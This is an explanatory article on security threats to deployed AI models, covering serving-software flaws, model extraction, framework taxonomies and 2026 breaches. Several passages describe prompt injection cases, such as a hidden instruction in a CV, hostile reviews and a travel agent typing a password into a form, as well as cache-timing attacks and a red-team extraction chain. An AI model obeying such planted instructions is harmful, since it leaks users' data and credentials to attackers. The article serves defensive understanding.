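# Security threats to deployed AI models: infrastructure attacks, model theft and adversarial robustness

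## What a deployed AI system consists of and who attacks it

A deployed AI model is a trained model that answers requests from real users. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Running it also requires computers, software that feeds it requests, and the accounts and suppliers that keep the software going. An attacker can break into this infrastructure, copy the model, or write inputs that make it misbehave. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that many AI systems are vulnerable both to attacks on the learned model and to conventional cyberattacks on the platform that runs it.

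### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an online retailer has adapted a language model to its trade and runs it on rented accelerators (chips built for neural network arithmetic) in a cloud data centre. Shoppers use the model through a chat window, where it answers questions and can look up their orders. The retailer also sells access to the same model to smaller shops, which send requests from their own software and pay by volume.

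A shopper logs in and asks where her parcel is and whether she can still return the shoes. The chat window passes her message to the API, the programming interface through which customers send requests to a hosted model and receive its outputs. The API's gateway checks who is calling, limits how many requests each caller can send, and counts tokens (word fragments) for billing. Attackers target the credentials used at this step: passwords, login sessions, and the secret keys that identify the paying shops. Someone who steals one of these keys can run up charges on the shop's account.

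Next the retailer's application assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process for this request. It starts with the system prompt, the retailer's standing instructions, then adds the shopper's message and any material that seems relevant, such as the returns policy, a product page or customer reviews. The model can't query the order database directly, so it outputs a request for the lookup tool. The application runs the lookup with its own database password, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Engineers call a system that works in this loop an agent. The context therefore contains personal data, and the application holds a password that gives access to far more than one shopper's record.

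The context then goes to the inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a scheduler picks requests from a queue and hands them to workers, which run the model. A worker first processes the whole context (prefill) and then produces the answer token by token (decode). The server stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

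Every request to the retailer's assistant opens with the same system prompt, so the server can reuse that part of the cache. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, the server splits the text into blocks and computes a label for each block from its tokens and the previous block's label. The server then matches a new request to the longest opening it shares with an earlier one. The labels don't record who sent the text, so one customer's request can reuse results computed for another's. At this step, an attacker could want the weights loaded in memory and ready to run, the cached text of many customers, or the computing capacity, which is expensive to rent.

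Finally the answer travels back to the chat window. What matters here is correct behaviour, because the shopper will act on what she reads.

Many companies rent the model as well as the hardware. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits a hosted service into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly and output. Usually the provider runs the first three and the customer assembles the context. The customer then has no access to the weights and has to trust the provider about which model is answering. That trust is sometimes misplaced. The paper cites a mid-2024 audit of nine providers serving Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs distributed differently from those of Meta's reference weights.

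A request to a classifier, such as one that scores the retailer's orders for fraud, goes through fewer steps because there is no context to assemble. The classifier takes a row of figures or an image and returns a label or a score.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. The retailer's system loses it if a stranger gets a shopper's order history by typing in her email address. Tenable (2026), a security company, found this failure in Chat AI, a chatbot from the firm Yuma AI that several online shops had built into their sites. Anyone could obtain a customer's purchases and shipping address without logging in, by supplying an email address or an order number. Tenable rated the flaw "High". Machine-learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where security engineers write "confidentiality", and Vassilev and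 colleagues note that they also use "privacy" to cover the secrecy of the model's weights and architecture.

Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends, and an attacker violates it by making the system serve the attacker's purpose. In the example, an attacker might get the assistant to send shoppers to a fraudulent refund line. Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram had a more serious failure, because it could change accounts as well as answer questions about them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May for getting the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account during a password reset. Intruders briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House, among others. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta's breach notification listed up to 20,225 affected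 accounts over nearly seven weeks.

According to ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026), the cause was that the recovery system did not properly check whether the address receiving the reset link matched the one on the account. Ordinary code can make that comparison, and nothing typed in a chat would get around it. The case is therefore evidence about missing conventional controls at least as much as about language models.

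Availability means that users get timely and reliable service. An attacker could send the retailer's assistant requests that force extremely long answers, so that shoppers wait while the retailer pays for the computing. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink, in which the attacker sends no requests but plants decoy puzzles in pages that a model retrieves. On one set of questions, the attack made models that write out their reasoning before answering take up to 46 times as long. Their answers stayed the same, so a user would notice only the delay. Researchers have studied such attacks much less than misbehaviour. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concentrate on whether the model behaves as intended, while availability and cost, accountability, and the honesty of the service together make up 13.3%.

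### Threat models, trust boundaries and access

A threat model specifies what to protect, who might attack it, and what access and resources the attacker has. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. One threat model for the retailer might describe an attacker who has an ordinary shopper's account, knows nothing about the model's internals, and will spend a week trying to access other people's orders.

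Without such a statement, calling a system "secure" means very little. Research on encrypted inference assumes a provider that snoops on its customers. Jailbreaks are user inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and research on them assumes an honest provider and a malicious user. Encryption that hides prompts from the cloud host does not protect against a shopper who asks for her neighbour's address.

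A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues count five in a hosted service. Four are easy to locate in the retailer's system: between the caller and the API, between tenants (customers who share the same servers), between a customer and the provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. The fifth is inside the model's context, between the system prompt, the shopper's message and fetched pages. Current models have no mechanism to enforce this boundary because all three arrive as tokens in one sequence.

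Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers know the model's weights, while black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know a model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that everyone uses. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system fares against the strongest attacker.

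Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection. An attacker can develop a hostile input on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and the same input sometimes works on a closed model. If the retailer built its assistant on an open-weight model, outsiders already know a good deal about its internals.

### The attackers, by access

| Attacker | Starting access | What is within reach at the retailer |
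|---|---|---|
| Outside user | The public chat window | Other shoppers' data, forbidden answers, computing time |
| Paying customer | An API key and a large volume of answers, sometimes with token probabilities or a service for further training | The model's behaviour, and in part its parameters |
| Author of content | A review, web page or email that enters the context | The assistant's answers and tool calls, other text in the context |
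| Another tenant | Requests or programs on the same hardware | Traces of other customers' requests, or interference with them |
| Insider | A staff account at the retailer or its cloud host | Weights, logs, credentials |
| Supplier | Model files, training data, software libraries | Hidden behaviour in the model, code on the servers |
| State service | Any of the above, with money and patience | Anything in the system, the weights included |

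These attackers cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A neighbouring tenant who sees none of the retailer's text may still learn something from how quickly the server replies. One person can also hold two positions, as when a merchant with an API key also writes product reviews.

Attackers who write hostile content are perhaps the least familiar kind, since they may never open the chat window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter and the software supplier are both honest, and the attack arrives in an ordinary document. This is called prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content a model reads divert it from its user's task.

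The shared cache lets one tenant attack another. The server replies faster when it has already cached the opening of a request, so a tenant can test guesses about someone else's text by timing the replies. Zhou and colleagues cite a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial API providers, which detected prompt caching at eight and sharing between users at seven of those. Wang and colleagues tampered with the server's record of which cached results belong to which request. One version of their attack put the victim's information in the attacker's answer, and the other used the attacker's text to steer the victim's answer. The developers of vLLM, a widely used inference server, confirmed the vulnerability and proposed a patch.

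Systems that belong to a single customer can also be poorly isolated from one another. The security firm Varonis found that an attacker who compromised one bot in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for customer-service chatbots, could watch its conversations, impersonate it and in some cases interfere with other bots in the same cloud project. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported that Google had issued a fix and that Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

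Insiders already have access that outside attackers try to gain. According to Chu, an agent's operator decides which tools it may call and what the logs record. A dishonest employee with that authority could therefore expand what the agent can do and reduce the evidence left in the logs.

Suppliers matter partly because stronger attackers use them to get in. On 31 March 2026 a group linked to North Korea compromised axios, a popular JavaScript package. For three hours the package delivered a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an intruder control of the machine, to potentially millions of developer environments, according to Tenable. Axios is not specific to AI, but a retailer whose chat window used it would still have been exposed. State attackers can combine supplier compromises with recruited insiders and years of effort, which is why the research organisation RAND grades protection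 for model weights by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

### What differs from ordinary software

When a rule in ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. The retailer's model has no line of code that determines whether it discloses an address. Training adjusted its weights until the outputs looked right on many examples, and its behaviour on other inputs is whatever those weights produce. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold however much computing power an attacker had. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. This applies to both the fraud classifier and the chatbot.

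Language models pose a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. Older software had a version of this problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw in language models similar. David C considers the comparison dangerous, and the disagreement is about how to fix the flaw. A database distinguishes commands from data, so programmers can use parameterised queries to guarantee that it never treats a customer's entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour the system prompt, or mark fetched text as data, but these measures make a successful injection less likely without ruling it out.

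David C therefore proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. The worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The retailer's risk depends heavily on whether the lookup tool can fetch any order in the database or only the logged-in shopper's orders. Chu ranks the environment, meaning web pages, files and tool outputs, as the source of instructions an agent should trust least, but finds that most agents in practice treat it as highly trusted.

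The last difference is how much paying customers can learn about the system by using it. Using an ordinary web service reveals little about its source code, but each answer from a model is a sample of the function the owner wants to protect, and customers can choose the questions. LLMmap, a tool that Zhou and colleagues describe, needs only eight exchanges to identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions an application uses. An attacker who knows the version can then choose attacks that suit it. An API that returns the probabilities of alternative tokens reveals more than one that returns only text. The retailer can withhold these probabilities but not the answers, because the smaller shops are paying for them.

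## How security frameworks divide the threats

One of the small shops that pay for the retailer's model could save the model's answers and train a competing model on them. This is a form of model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers to queries), and the main security frameworks classify it differently. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST taxonomy, class it as a privacy compromise. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats it as exfiltration, the removal of something valuable. Zhou and colleagues point out that OWASP, an open community that publishes lists of software risks, put it under "Unbounded Consumption" in 2025, alongside attacks that run up the victim's bill. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the runtime threats of the AI supply chain. Each placement is defensible because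 the frameworks sort attacks by different criteria.

### What each framework sorts by

NIST's taxonomy describes an attack by the type of system (predictive, like the fraud classifier, or generative, like the assistant), the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mostly by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, with a further heading for misuse of generative models. Prompt injection appears under all four headings, since hostile instructions can slow a system, corrupt its answers, leak its data or unlock forbidden uses. The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, but this describes how an attacker gets in, and such attacks could lead to any of these violations. The current edition is by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025.

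Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) sorts risks by where they arise in a system, which it divides into data, infrastructure, model and application. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describe the framework's risk map, which shows where 15 common risks arise and which controls address them. Google also offers a self-assessment with the framework. An engineering team can look up the part it runs, but many attacks involve more than one part. Curry and Chuvakin class filtering hostile prompts as a model control and limiting an agent's permissions as an application control, and the retailer would need both to deal with one hostile product review.

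ATLAS sets out an attack in order, with a column, or tactic, for each aim the attacker pursues from reconnaissance to final impact. MITRE copied this layout from ATT&CK, its catalogue of intrusions into ordinary corporate networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two specific to AI are gaining access to the model, through queries or by having the weights, and staging the attack, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. These counts date quickly because MITRE now publishes a new release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

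OWASP ranks the security risks to LLM applications. Its 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, puts prompt injection first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which ranked sixth in 2025, means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. The lower-ranked risks are those from suppliers, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for retrieval), and careless handling of the model's output. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents; CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* gives the number as 7,714. This is better evidence than opinion alone, but victims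 can only report the attacks they notice, so the data may miss customers who quietly copy a model. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, which covers risks such as goal hijacking and tool misuse.

Chang and colleagues classify threats by the attacker's objective. They list 19 objectives, which they divide into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that many serve several. For example, they put prompt injection against groups of agents under goal hijacking, but it can equally help an attacker steal data or gain higher privileges. They also rate their own framework and others on seven dimensions, and give only their own full marks on all seven. Their "No" for ATLAS on multi-agent systems and tools is out of date, because MITRE has since expanded its coverage of agents.

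The Chinese scheme is the broadest. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued a version every year since 2024, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those in its application, and secondary risks that follow from its use. An appendix covers agents. The preface also goes beyond attacks on deployed models, warning of cyberattacks that people carry out with AI and of systems that improve themselves faster than humans can foresee or control.

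| Framework | Version | Divides the field by | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Property violated, for predictive and generative systems | Outside |
| Google SAIF | Launched 2023; 15 risks as of January 2026 | Part of the system | Outside; Google handles it separately |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly; counts above from May 2026 | Attacker's aim at each stage | Outside |
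| OWASP, language models | August 2026 | Ranked list of ten risks | Partly, through misinformation |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | List of ten risks in autonomous behaviour | Partly, through rogue agents |
| Cisco | December 2025 | Attacker's objective, then technique | Inside, as 25 content categories |
| China, TC260 | 3.0, September 2026 | Origin of the risk: technology, application or wider effects | Inside |

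Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations and found that none requires providers to let customers check which model answered them or whether the billed token count is right. They used OWASP's 2025 list, but none of the ten headings in the 2026 list mentions this problem either.

### Route, loss and robustness

The everyday labels "infrastructure", "theft" and "robustness" do not match any of these schemes. "Infrastructure" describes how the attacker got in, "theft" describes what the owner lost, and "robustness" describes how well the model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses the inputs. One incident can therefore fit several of the labels, or only one.

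An intruder who exploits a bug in the inference server to read files can copy the model's weights. This is model theft through an infrastructure attack, and it gives the intruder everything that an extraction attack tries to obtain. Robustness plays no part, because the model never processes a hostile input. The theft also falls outside adversarial machine learning as Vassilev and colleagues define it, since the bug has nothing to do with the statistical nature of the model.

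A paying customer can train a rival model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation, without breaking into any system. Each request carries a valid key and the model answers it correctly, so neither patched servers nor a perfectly robust model would prevent the loss. The copying is wrongful because the owner prohibits it. Distillation is standard practice where the owner permits it, and the traffic may look much the same either way.

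An agent that books travel may have a password in its context. If a hostile web page contains instructions to type the password into a form and the agent complies, the attacker has used content to exploit the model's lack of robustness and steal a credential. If that password opens a server, an infrastructure compromise follows. Under OWASP's 2026 list, this single event would count as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and probably as excessive agency too.

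When a model's weights are public, nobody can steal them, but robustness matters more because every attacker has white-box access and can take their time developing hostile inputs. The operator must still protect its customer data, credentials and rented computing capacity, and verify that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. If the operator adapted the model with its own sales records, the adapted weights may be worth stealing even though the original is free.

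### Separate categories, and attacks that chain them

Keeping the three threats separate is useful in practice because they involve different attackers, defenses and tests. Someone who breaks into servers, a competitor who pays to query the model and the author of a hostile web page need different skills and leave different traces. Training the model to ignore hostile product reviews won't help if someone steals an administrator password, and such reviews can still reach the model when access to the weight files is tightly controlled. A penetration tester tries to reach the weight files, an extraction test measures how good a copy can be made with a given number of queries, and a robustness test measures how often hostile inputs succeed. Because these results measure different things, the retailer would learn very little from averaging them into one security score.

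The objection to dividing threats this way is that real attackers combine these methods. CyberDefenders recounts a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team, employees who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve resources it should have refused. The team extracted the model only to prepare the second attack. Microsoft did not sell the model, so an assessment of theft alone would probably have ranked it low.

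One attack can also make another more or less effective, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives examples of both. Poisoning, the corruption of training data, can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. But a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger activates, can make later extraction less effective. A defender therefore can't estimate the total risk by adding up the risks of separate attacks.

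Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an application attacked across four trust boundaries. A hostile page plants instructions, the agent sends its context to the attacker, another tenant recovers the system prompt from reply times, and a reseller swaps in a cheaper model and overcounts tokens. Only the first two steps depend on each other, and the rest are separate attacks that happen at the same time. Their review of 120 studies is stronger evidence of the problem, because only seven of the studies involve more than one layer of the service and none tests how defences at different layers work together.

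A grid of routes against losses answers much of this objection. It keeps the categories apart and still shows where one attack can lead to another. For the retailer it might look like this:

| Route in | Loss of the model | Loss of data or credentials | Loss of correct behaviour | Loss of service or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, accounts and staff | Intruder copies the weight files | Dishonest employee reads shoppers' orders in the logs | Intruder rewrites the system prompt | Thief runs up charges on a shop's API key |
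| Suppliers | Tampered library sends out the weights | Tampered library records shoppers' messages | Downloaded model contains a backdoor | Tampered update crashes the inference server |
| Shared hardware | Reply times hint at the model's architecture | Reply times confirm a guess about another customer's text | Altered cache records steer another customer's answer | Another tenant's heavy load delays replies |
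| Requests through the chat window or API | Paying shop trains a rival on the answers | Shopper talks the assistant into showing a neighbour's order | Altered order gets past the fraud classifier | Requests force extremely long answers |
| Content the model reads | None, unless a tool can reach the weight files | Hostile review makes the assistant disclose an order | Hostile review sends shoppers to a fake refund line | Planted puzzles lengthen the model's reasoning |

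A chain of attacks is a path through the grid. If the retailer had put a server password in the assistant's context, an attacker could have used a hostile review to extract it and then used the password to copy the weights, moving from the bottom row to the top. The Microsoft exercise stays in the row for requests and moves from the loss of the model to the loss of correct behaviour, and then to the loss of money.

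Robustness has no row or column of its own, but it affects how easily an attacker succeeds in the bottom two rows. It doesn't matter in every cell, because the shop that trains a rival model needs only correct answers. The grid also helps defenders choose controls. Some controls, such as checking downloaded model files, close a route. Others, such as restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in shopper's orders, limit a loss whether the attack arrives in a chat message or in a review.

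The grid doesn't show how likely the threats in each cell are. The column for loss of the model includes both reply times that hint at an architecture and an intruder who copies the weights, which are hardly comparable. The grid also doesn't capture interactions, such as the backdoor that hampers extraction. The retailer would still have to estimate likelihood and damage for each cell.

### Where security ends and safety begins

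Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". Their definition of AI security covers accountability and protection against unauthorised use and attacks on availability and integrity. The simplest way to separate the two fields is to ask whether somebody is trying to cause the failure. Vassilev and colleagues apply this test by excluding flaws, such as inaccuracy, that do harm without an adversary. Google's *Why SAIF?* divides the two by programme, with SAIF covering security and Google's wider responsible AI practices covering safety and fairness.

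Whether jailbreaks are a security threat is disputed. They count as one by the test of intent, because the user is deliberately defeating a control, and ATLAS includes jailbreaking among its techniques. But the user is entitled to use the service and might not take anything from its owner. Any harm usually falls on a third party, such as the victim of malware that the model wrote. The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on the output, since the same trick could produce an insulting poem or working malware, and a security team has no special expertise in judging which content is dangerous.

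The frameworks classify jailbreaks differently. NIST puts the circumvention of a model's restrictions under misuse, separate from attacks on integrity. Chang and colleagues classify the jailbreak as an attack technique and its output under one of 25 categories of harmful content, which include malware, hate speech and self-harm. They recommend testing combinations of the two to learn which jailbreaks produce which kinds of content. This approach seems more useful, since a developer can block a known jailbreak and still have a poorly defined content policy, or the reverse.

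Intent is less useful for classifying problems with agents. An agent that cancels the wrong orders by mistake does the same damage as one that followed malicious instructions in a review, and the operator may not know at first which happened. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do. These limits work in both cases, so the operator can impose them before knowing whether the problem is one of safety or security.

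Part of the disagreement is linguistic. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the English title of its framework and as "security" in its own name. This may help explain why the framework covers both adversarial attacks and loss of control.

### What researchers have studied

Frameworks show which threats experts recognise, but not how much research each has received. Zhou and colleagues reviewed security research on language models offered as services. They searched four scholarly databases for work up to June 2026, followed citations and ran extra searches. They selected 120 studies: 52 on attacks, 18 on measurements or benchmarks, and 50 on defences.

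One author coded every study, and a second independently coded 30 chosen at random. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They assigned each study to one or more of six security goals, so the counts add up to more than 120.

| Goal | What it requires | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's policy and gives instructions their proper priority | 53 (44.2%) |
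| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, outputs and training data stay private | 46 (38.3%) |
| Model and application confidentiality | Weights, architecture and system prompts stay private | 25 (20.8%) |
| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the billing that the contract promises | 7 (5.8%) |
| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and affordable under attack | 5 (4.2%) |
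| Accountability and provenance | Others can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 5 (4.2%) |

The last three goals together account for 16 studies, or 13.3%, counting only once the study that addresses two of them. None of the 50 defences concerns availability and cost, although providers charge by the token and OWASP and ATLAS both list resource abuse as a threat.

Zhou and colleagues note that their results depend on their search terms and preferred venues, and warn that the percentages describe only their own collection. Recent work is under-represented. They found 55 studies from 2024 and 28 from 2025, and attribute the drop to slow indexing and citation. The real imbalance in the main comparison is probably larger than 44.2% to 13.3%, because they ran additional searches for service integrity and availability but included only representative studies of behavioural integrity, since there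 were so many.

A small share of research doesn't prove that a threat is neglected, since the threat might be minor. The audit of Llama endpoints suggests that threats to service integrity are not minor. The review also excludes general cloud and hardware security, so it can't show how much attention researchers give to intruders who copy weight files from a server.

Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 included a service in commercial use, compared with 15 of the 50 defences. Only five of the 20 defences of behavioural integrity were tested against a full adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Five studies include attackers in the supply chain, but none of the 50 defences addresses them.

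## Infrastructure compromise

Infrastructure compromise is unauthorised access to the computers, software, accounts or suppliers that a model depends on. Zhou and colleagues left general cloud and hardware security out of their review, but many of the most damaging incidents of 2026 began in those areas. An intruder could get into the retailer's system through a bug in the inference server or with a key stolen from a supplier. Another customer on the same hardware could pick up traces of the retailer's traffic without breaking in. In 2026 the intruders included AI models that their own developers were testing.

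### Flaws in the serving software

An inference server for a large model often consists of several programs, because the weights don't fit on one accelerator, and these programs constantly exchange messages. Each program holds its data in memory as objects, such as a request with its text, settings and place in the queue. To send an object, a program converts it to bytes. The receiver then rebuilds the object from those bytes, which is called deserialisation.

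A cautious format such as JSON carries only plain values like numbers, text and lists. Python's pickle format can also carry instructions for rebuilding the object, including which functions the receiver should run. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose what code the receiver executes. This does little harm between two programs on a closed machine, but it is dangerous on a connection that strangers can reach. (Some model files use pickle too, so a downloaded model can carry hostile code in the same way.)

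Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, found this flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used a messaging library called ZeroMQ, and one of the library's convenience functions unpickled every message it received. The code did not check who had sent the message, so anyone who could connect could run programs on the machine. Oligo then examined other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. It published the findings together in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

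Developers spread the flaw by copying one another's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's framework but does not show that the other projects copied it from there.

Meta switched to JSON in October 2024. In May 2025 the vLLM project replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one as the default, and NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that only someone with a secret key can compute, so that the server can reject messages from anyone without the key. Modular changed to a safer format in June. When Oligo published, SGLang had incomplete fixes and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was still vulnerable. Oligo calls such cases "shadow vulnerabilities" because they have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, so a company that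 checks its software against the catalogue would not find them.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. The number of vulnerable machines is probably smaller, since ZeroMQ has many uses besides inference. Oligo demonstrated the flaw by running its own code on TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server, but it describes no criminal attack through ShadowMQ.

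LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory for models that handle text and images, had a flaw that let outsiders send requests from behind the operator's firewall. It would fetch an image from any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's own network. In April 2026 the security company Sysdig reported that the first attempt to exploit the flaw on its LMDeploy honeypot, a decoy server that records what attackers do, came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the public advisory. In about eight minutes the intruder used the image loader to look for databases and for the cloud service that issues credentials to machines. Nobody lost data, and a single observation can't establish a typical delay, but a company that installs updates once a week would have fixed the flaw days after this attempt.

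Authentication between the server's own programs stops a stranger's message before the receiver unpacks it. Network isolation also helps against undiscovered flaws. The retailer can accept these messages only from its own machines, and it can block the inference server from reaching the credential service or anything else it doesn't need. These rules would have blocked the LMDeploy intruder's requests.

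Isolation is much weaker once an intruder controls one of the permitted machines, because the intruder can then use a flaw like ShadowMQ to reach the rest of the cluster. Similarly, NVIDIA's HMAC doesn't stop an attacker who has obtained the key. Patching removes the flaw, but someone has to write the patch and the operator has to know that it runs the affected code, which is harder when code has been copied between projects.

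### Stolen credentials and compromised suppliers

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), reconstructs the incident from the notices of the companies involved. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored API keys and access tokens. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic.

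The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruder used that company to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. On 9 November Fireworks said in a fuller account that the intruders had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". By mid-November Fireworks had not explained how the first credentials leaked.

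Notion, the maker of note and document software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort its customers' AI chats by type of use. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks told the company on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it held at Fireworks the day after, but both breaches had already happened by then. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer data, and Notion found chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

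Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. This protects only people who didn't type anything revealing, and Notion advised the affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion later found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", as quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Yang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), written for the Chinese site DoNews, summarises the Fireworks bulletin, which describes zero retention as the default for the company's inference service and reports no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked. The two companies' statements are hard to reconcile unless Notion's chats were in another part of the system, such as stored datasets. Neither company has publicly clarified this.

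Two other customers lost data because of the access they had given Fireworks. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks found the misuse, an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for it, without setting off Uber's alarms. Uber learned of the problem on 9 October and cut the connection. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained working credentials, which led to Cursor's marketplace serving a tampered extension for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for about 11 hours. Marc David notes that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

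Fireworks is the only company in these incidents where any source reports access to model weights, and it is unclear what was lost. Claims Journal ties the "incomplete models" to the early October breach, while KIberblick ties them to the second breach. "Incomplete" could mean part of a file, which is of little use, or a model that had not finished training, which may already work fairly well. Yang's Chinese wording suggests the latter. No source reports that anyone took a complete, working model.

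#### Stolen access to models

Fireworks was one of many companies attacked. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a post for the cloud security company Wiz, lists nine AI development platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and three more added in updates from early November. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that connects the cases, but in the published accounts the intruders all searched for stored settings, especially those that give access to AI models. Three of the companies reported signs that swarms of AI agents had carried out the attacks.

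Such keys are valuable because large models are expensive to run. In a crime known as LLMjacking, thieves resell the access cheaply and the owner gets the bill. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen company keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request. For the next few days, a small program made 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it was still valid.

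On the fourth day the thieves started using one of the keys in bulk. They made about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, and about 90% succeeded. Rate limits blocked only about 6%, because the key's permissions let the thieves spread their calls across regions.

Some victims incurred more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in one day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the attackers' access (Google Cloud, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, 2026, quoted in Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). These are among the worst cases that Google's incident responders saw, so a typical theft probably costs less.

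#### Stolen prompts

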